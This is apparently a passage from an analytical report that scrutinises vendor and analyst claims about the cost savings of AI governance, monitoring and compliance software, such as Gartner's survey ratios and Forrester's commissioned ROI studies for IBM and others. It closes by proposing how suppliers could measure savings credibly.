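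Gartner mentions no audit or other outside measure of effectiveness, so respondents presumably rated their own organisations. A manager who persuaded the board to pay for a platform has a motive to believe that governance has improved.

Cause and effect may also run the other way. An organisation that already governs its AI well knows which systems it has and who is responsible for each, so it can put a platform to use quickly. In the 2025 release, for example, organisations that extended generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value from it. Wider use may create value, but a firm is also more likely to extend a system that has already proved valuable.

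Selection could produce the whole ratio even if platforms had no effect. Suppose 110 of the 360 organisations have large compliance departments, and 60 per cent of these organisations govern AI highly effectively, compared with 10 per cent of the other 250. Suppose also that owning a platform changes neither share.

| | With a platform | Highly effective | Without a platform | Highly effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
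| Large compliance department | 85 | 51 | 25 | 15 |
| Small or none | 20 | 2 | 230 | 23 |
| Total | 105 | 53 (50%) | 255 | 38 (15%) |

Organisations that own a platform are 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective, but this may be because organisations with large compliance departments buy most of the platforms. That buying pattern is hypothetical, but Gartner could test the explanation by publishing the ratio separately for organisations with similar compliance budgets.

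Even a causal effect of this size would reveal nothing about labour, because better governance can take more work.

### A forecast of 20 per cent

In the 2026 release, Gartner projects that effective governance technologies "could reduce regulatory expenses by 20%". *AI Governance Has Become a Board-Level Priority*, a page by the supplier Credo AI promoting Gartner's market guide, says more firmly that the technologies "will decrease" compliance costs by 20 per cent by 2028. Gartner's guide dates from November 2025, three months before the release, so Credo AI may be repeating the guide's wording. The page also notes that Gartner's research publications consist of opinions, which readers should not treat as statements of fact.

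Neither page explains how Gartner arrived at 20 per cent, whose costs it covers, or whether the saving takes account of the price of the software. If it doesn't, the software could cost more than it saves. Gartner expects spending on AI governance to pass $1 billion by 2030, and AI regulation to drive "$1 billion in total compliance spend" by then. If the second figure covers all compliance work after a 20 per cent saving, the saving is worth $250 million, a quarter of what organisations would spend on governance. More likely, both figures describe spending on software, so neither gives the total compliance cost needed to calculate what a 20 per cent saving is worth.

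The forecast will also be hard to check. Most high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, so a provider's costs will probably rise by 2028 whatever software it buys. The 20 per cent fall would then have to be measured against what the provider would have spent without the software, which nobody will observe directly.

A saving of 20 per cent is plausible, since a tool that automates 30 per cent of the labour could save about that much. For a system that needs 743 hours of labour a year at €32 an hour, that saving is worth about €4,800 a year, so a firm with one such system would lose money on any licence that cost more.

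### How five interviews become a return of 218 per cent

Many suppliers commission the research firm Forrester to estimate the return on investment (ROI) from their products. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of IBM OpenPages With Watson* (2020) is a good example because it shows nearly all the arithmetic. OpenPages is a general product for managing risk and compliance, so the hours it saves are on risk work across the whole firm, not specifically on AI systems.

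IBM supplied the names of five customers, all in financial services, and Forrester interviewed them without IBM present. Forrester then invented a composite organisation that resembled them, a global financial company with 10,000 employees, $10 billion in revenue and 750 OpenPages accounts, and all the savings figures are for that composite.

To estimate labour savings, Forrester assumed that each of eight departments had spent 20 days a month updating its risk records and 15 days writing risk reports. OpenPages cut both by 40 per cent in the first year. Including a smaller saving on supporting audits, the departments saved 11,072 hours. Forrester added 15,600 hours for an internal audit team of 50 people who each became 15 per cent more efficient. It valued an hour at $50, but sensibly counted only half the money, since staff don't turn all the time they save into useful work, and took off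 another 5 per cent for uncertainty.

Forrester treated fines as an expected loss. It assumed that without OpenPages the company had a 10 per cent chance each year of a $30 million fine, and that OpenPages reduced this chance by a fifth in the first year:

$30,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = $600,000

The company doesn't receive this money. In nine years out of ten it would have paid no fine anyway.

The table gives the first year's calculation and the three-year totals, in which Forrester discounted later years by 10 per cent a year.

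| Item | First year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Less work on risk management | 26,672 hours × $50 × 50%, less 5% | $1.65 million |
| Avoided fines | $600,000, less 10% | $1.66 million |
| Avoided costs of old systems | $340,000 for software and upkeep, $450,000 for training time, less 10% | $1.77 million |
| Cost of OpenPages | $299,000 to set up, then $653,500 | $1.60 million |

The three benefits come to $5.08 million, so

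ROI = (5.08 − 1.60) / 1.60 ≈ 218 per cent

Without the avoided fines, the return falls to 114 per cent. If the company counts only the reduced work on risk management, the return is 3 per cent, so these savings barely cover the cost of the product. They also depend on the audit team's 15 per cent, which Forrester includes in its calculation table but doesn't explain in the text. Without it, the savings fall to about $730,000, less than half the cost.

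Five interviews can't establish the effect on fines. A researcher would need records covering about 3,200 company-years with OpenPages, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the yearly risk of a fine from 10 to 8 per cent. The estimate may be a reasonable judgement by experienced risk managers, but it is much less certain than the licence fee in the same calculation.

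Forrester (2023) repeated the exercise for IBM with four interviews and reported a return of 249 per cent, which IBM now advertises beside an online calculator for potential buyers. The return rose only because estimated costs fell from $1.6 million to $874,000. Estimated benefits also fell, from $5.1 million to $3.05 million, even though the new composite company had three and a half times as many employees. The avoided fines matter less in this version, and the return without them is still about 170 per cent. But Forrester lists the reduction in reporting effort, the main source of the labour saving, as an assumption.

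Forrester states that IBM paid for these studies, warns that it makes no assumptions about other organisations' returns, and advises readers to insert their own estimates. A lender that did so could use the studies as a checklist of costs, particularly the training and support that a supplier's quotation might leave out.

### Commissioned studies of monitoring and MLOps tools

Forrester has also studied products much closer to MLOps. *The Projected Total Economic Impact™ Of Explainable AI And Model Monitoring* (2020) covers IBM software that monitors models and explains their outputs. The study projects a 35 to 50 per cent reduction in monitoring effort, based on four customers who were still using a pilot or beta version.

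That percentage applies to less than one full-time job. Forrester assumed that monitoring one live model took 0.3 of a data scientist's time, and concluded that 15 data scientists could develop at most 50 models. But it also assumed that only 5 per cent of developed models went live. On those assumptions, two or three models were live, and monitoring them took about three quarters of one data scientist's time. Cutting this by 35 to 50 per cent would save roughly 550 to 780 hours a year, which is useful but far too little to explain the projected benefits of $4.1 million to $15.6 million over three years. Those benefits are extra profit from deploying more models, and more accurate ones. Forrester mentions a lower risk of fines for biased models but gives it no value.

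Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Monte Carlo’s Data + AI Observability Platform* (2025) draws on information from eight people at six organisations and reports a return of 358 per cent. Its composite company has six data problems a month. Each used to occupy eight engineers for ten hours and keep twelve analysts waiting for three. Forrester assumed that Monte Carlo's product reduced this time by 80 per cent in the first year, saving about 6,700 hours. A manager at a stock exchange had estimated a 90 per cent reduction, while one at a food company put the efficiency gain for data staff at 50 to 60 per cent.

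This is reasonable evidence that customers find data faults sooner and spend less time on them. But the hours saved are for repairing data, and they account for only about a fifth of the benefits. The largest benefit is revenue the company avoids losing. Forrester lists help with regulations among the benefits it did not quantify.

Other suppliers publish similar figures. Domino Data Lab (2021) announced a return of 542 per cent for its MLOps platform, and Forrester calculated a return of 210 per cent for MLOps with Red Hat's software from interviews with three decision-makers. MetricStream advertises a return of 133 per cent for general compliance software. OneTrust (2024) reports the figure closest to a measure of compliance labour, a 75 per cent improvement in a privacy team's productivity. It also reports a "75% reduction in regulatory risk", but such a figure can depend heavily on an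 assumed probability, as the OpenPages study shows.

All these returns are positive, as expected, since suppliers have little reason to advertise a study that found a loss. Returns of 133 and 542 per cent also don't show how much better one product is than another, because the composite companies and the benefits counted differ from study to study.

### IBM's halved audit fees

IBM advertises a "50% reduction in internal audit fees" on the page for its AI governance product, watsonx.governance, but does not name a customer or give a baseline or time period.

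The figure probably comes from a company that ships liquefied gas. IBM's *Navigating complex governance, risk and compliance at Navigator Gas* describes how the company adopted Deloitte Sense, a system built on OpenPages. The company adapted it for Sarbanes–Oxley, the US law on financial reporting, and reduced internal audit fees by more than 50 per cent. The case study mentions no AI system that the company needed to govern.

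Navigator Gas also set up its own risk and assurance team, and IBM attributes the reduction to the team and the software together. A new team can replace fees with salaries. For example, if a firm pays outside auditors €400,000 a year, then hires two people for €220,000 a year and halves the outside work, its fees fall by 50 per cent but its total cost rises to €420,000.

According to the case study, internal audits used to need up to eight people, one of whom did only administrative work, and the software now handles much of the administration. If the other seven did little administration, the software could have saved at most about an eighth of the team's time.

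IBM may be justified in using the figure, since it presents watsonx.governance and OpenPages together and features another OpenPages customer on the same page. Some of the page's other numbers do come from governing AI. IBM reports a "150% increase in operational efficiency" at the technology company Infosys, which governs more than 2,700 AI uses with the product. But IBM doesn't define operational efficiency, so a buyer can't convert the 150 per cent into hours.

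### DuploCloud's 70 to 80 per cent and Deeploy's smaller burden

DuploCloud, which sells software for setting up secure cloud systems, advertises that it automates "70-80% of the required technical controls" for the AI Act. It does not list the controls it counted. In describing Article 12, it calls for tamper-proof log storage, which may be good practice but isn't in the article, so some of the "required" controls may not be in the Act.

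Some controls also take much more work than others. Switching on encryption counts as one control, and so might building a screen where loan officers can override a score. DuploCloud states clearly that it leaves the override to the customer, along with the code that logs decisions, fairness testing, model documentation, risk classification and the conformity assessment.

The 2021 forecast by Renda and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. If all 116 hours for records, robustness and accuracy counted as technical controls, automating 75 per cent of them would save 87 hours, or about 12 per cent of the 743 hours a year.

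DuploCloud's comparison with manual work is equally hard to verify. The company says building the controls by hand costs $400,000 to $800,000, more than ten times the 2021 forecast for all five requirements, but cites no source. It also promises compliant infrastructure "in 1 week instead of 6 months", but its own migration plan takes four weeks. Four weeks would still be a large improvement if the six-month figure were right.

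Deeploy, whose MLOps platform collects compliance evidence automatically, makes a more modest claim. Its progress report for March 2025 to February 2026 appears on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, under the title *FIRST MLOPS INTEGRATING REAL-TIME RISK MANAGEMENT, COMPLIANCE AND EXPLAINABILITY*. Deeploy reports that automatic evidence collection "significantly" reduces the manual documentation burden, but does not give the hours saved, the number of users or how it measured the reduction. It lists lower compliance costs only as a potential impact.

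The claim comes from a project's report on its own progress, and the page describes no independent measurement of the savings. Readers may still give it extra weight because it appears on an official website. Deeploy says it validated the platform with organisations including the drug company Novo Nordisk, so the product has had contact with real users. But the report doesn't specify what the validation tested, and a platform can work well in a company's cloud without saving its compliance staff any time.

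### What suppliers can say in reply

Suppliers have good reasons for publishing so little. The best evidence would come from customers' incident records and time sheets, but a customer such as a bank may refuse to release them because they would expose its weaknesses to competitors and regulators. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties also don't apply yet, so no supplier could have measured a full year of compliance with them.

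Suppliers can still publish some useful figures without breaching confidentiality. Forrester's study for Monte Carlo describes interviewees by job and industry without naming their employers, and a supplier could report the hours spent before and after installation in the same way. It would also need to state how many customers it asked and how many refused, because the customers with the largest savings are probably the most willing to share them.

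A supplier can also point out that customers keep paying. Customers know their own work better than any outside researcher, and a firm that gets nothing from a tool should eventually cancel it. The suppliers' figures in the review by Naveed and colleagues often describe how much a tool is used. Coralogix claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and Superwise reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs.

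Renewal is some evidence that a tool is worth having, but weak evidence that it lowers compliance costs. The startup that installed Langfuse liked it for debugging, and would probably have kept it if the Act had been repealed. A bank may renew because its old logs and checks work only with that supplier's product, or because an auditor expects it to have such a tool. The person who signs the contract may never have to deal with the alerts. Renewals would be much stronger evidence of lower compliance costs if the customers could switch within a week and their compliance staff made the decision.

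Cost is the strongest objection to experiments. Suppose a system's audit hours typically differ from the average by 40 per cent. A researcher would then need about 63 systems with the tool and 63 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent saving. Most suppliers could not afford to recruit 126 companies with one system each.

A bank with 200 similar systems could run the experiment alone. It would probably install the tool in stages anyway, so it could choose the first 100 systems at random and compare the hours staff spend on each group before installing the tool on the rest. The main extra expense would be keeping time sheets. A supplier could offer the bank a discount in exchange for permission to publish the result, provided both agree beforehand to publish it even if the tool saves nothing.
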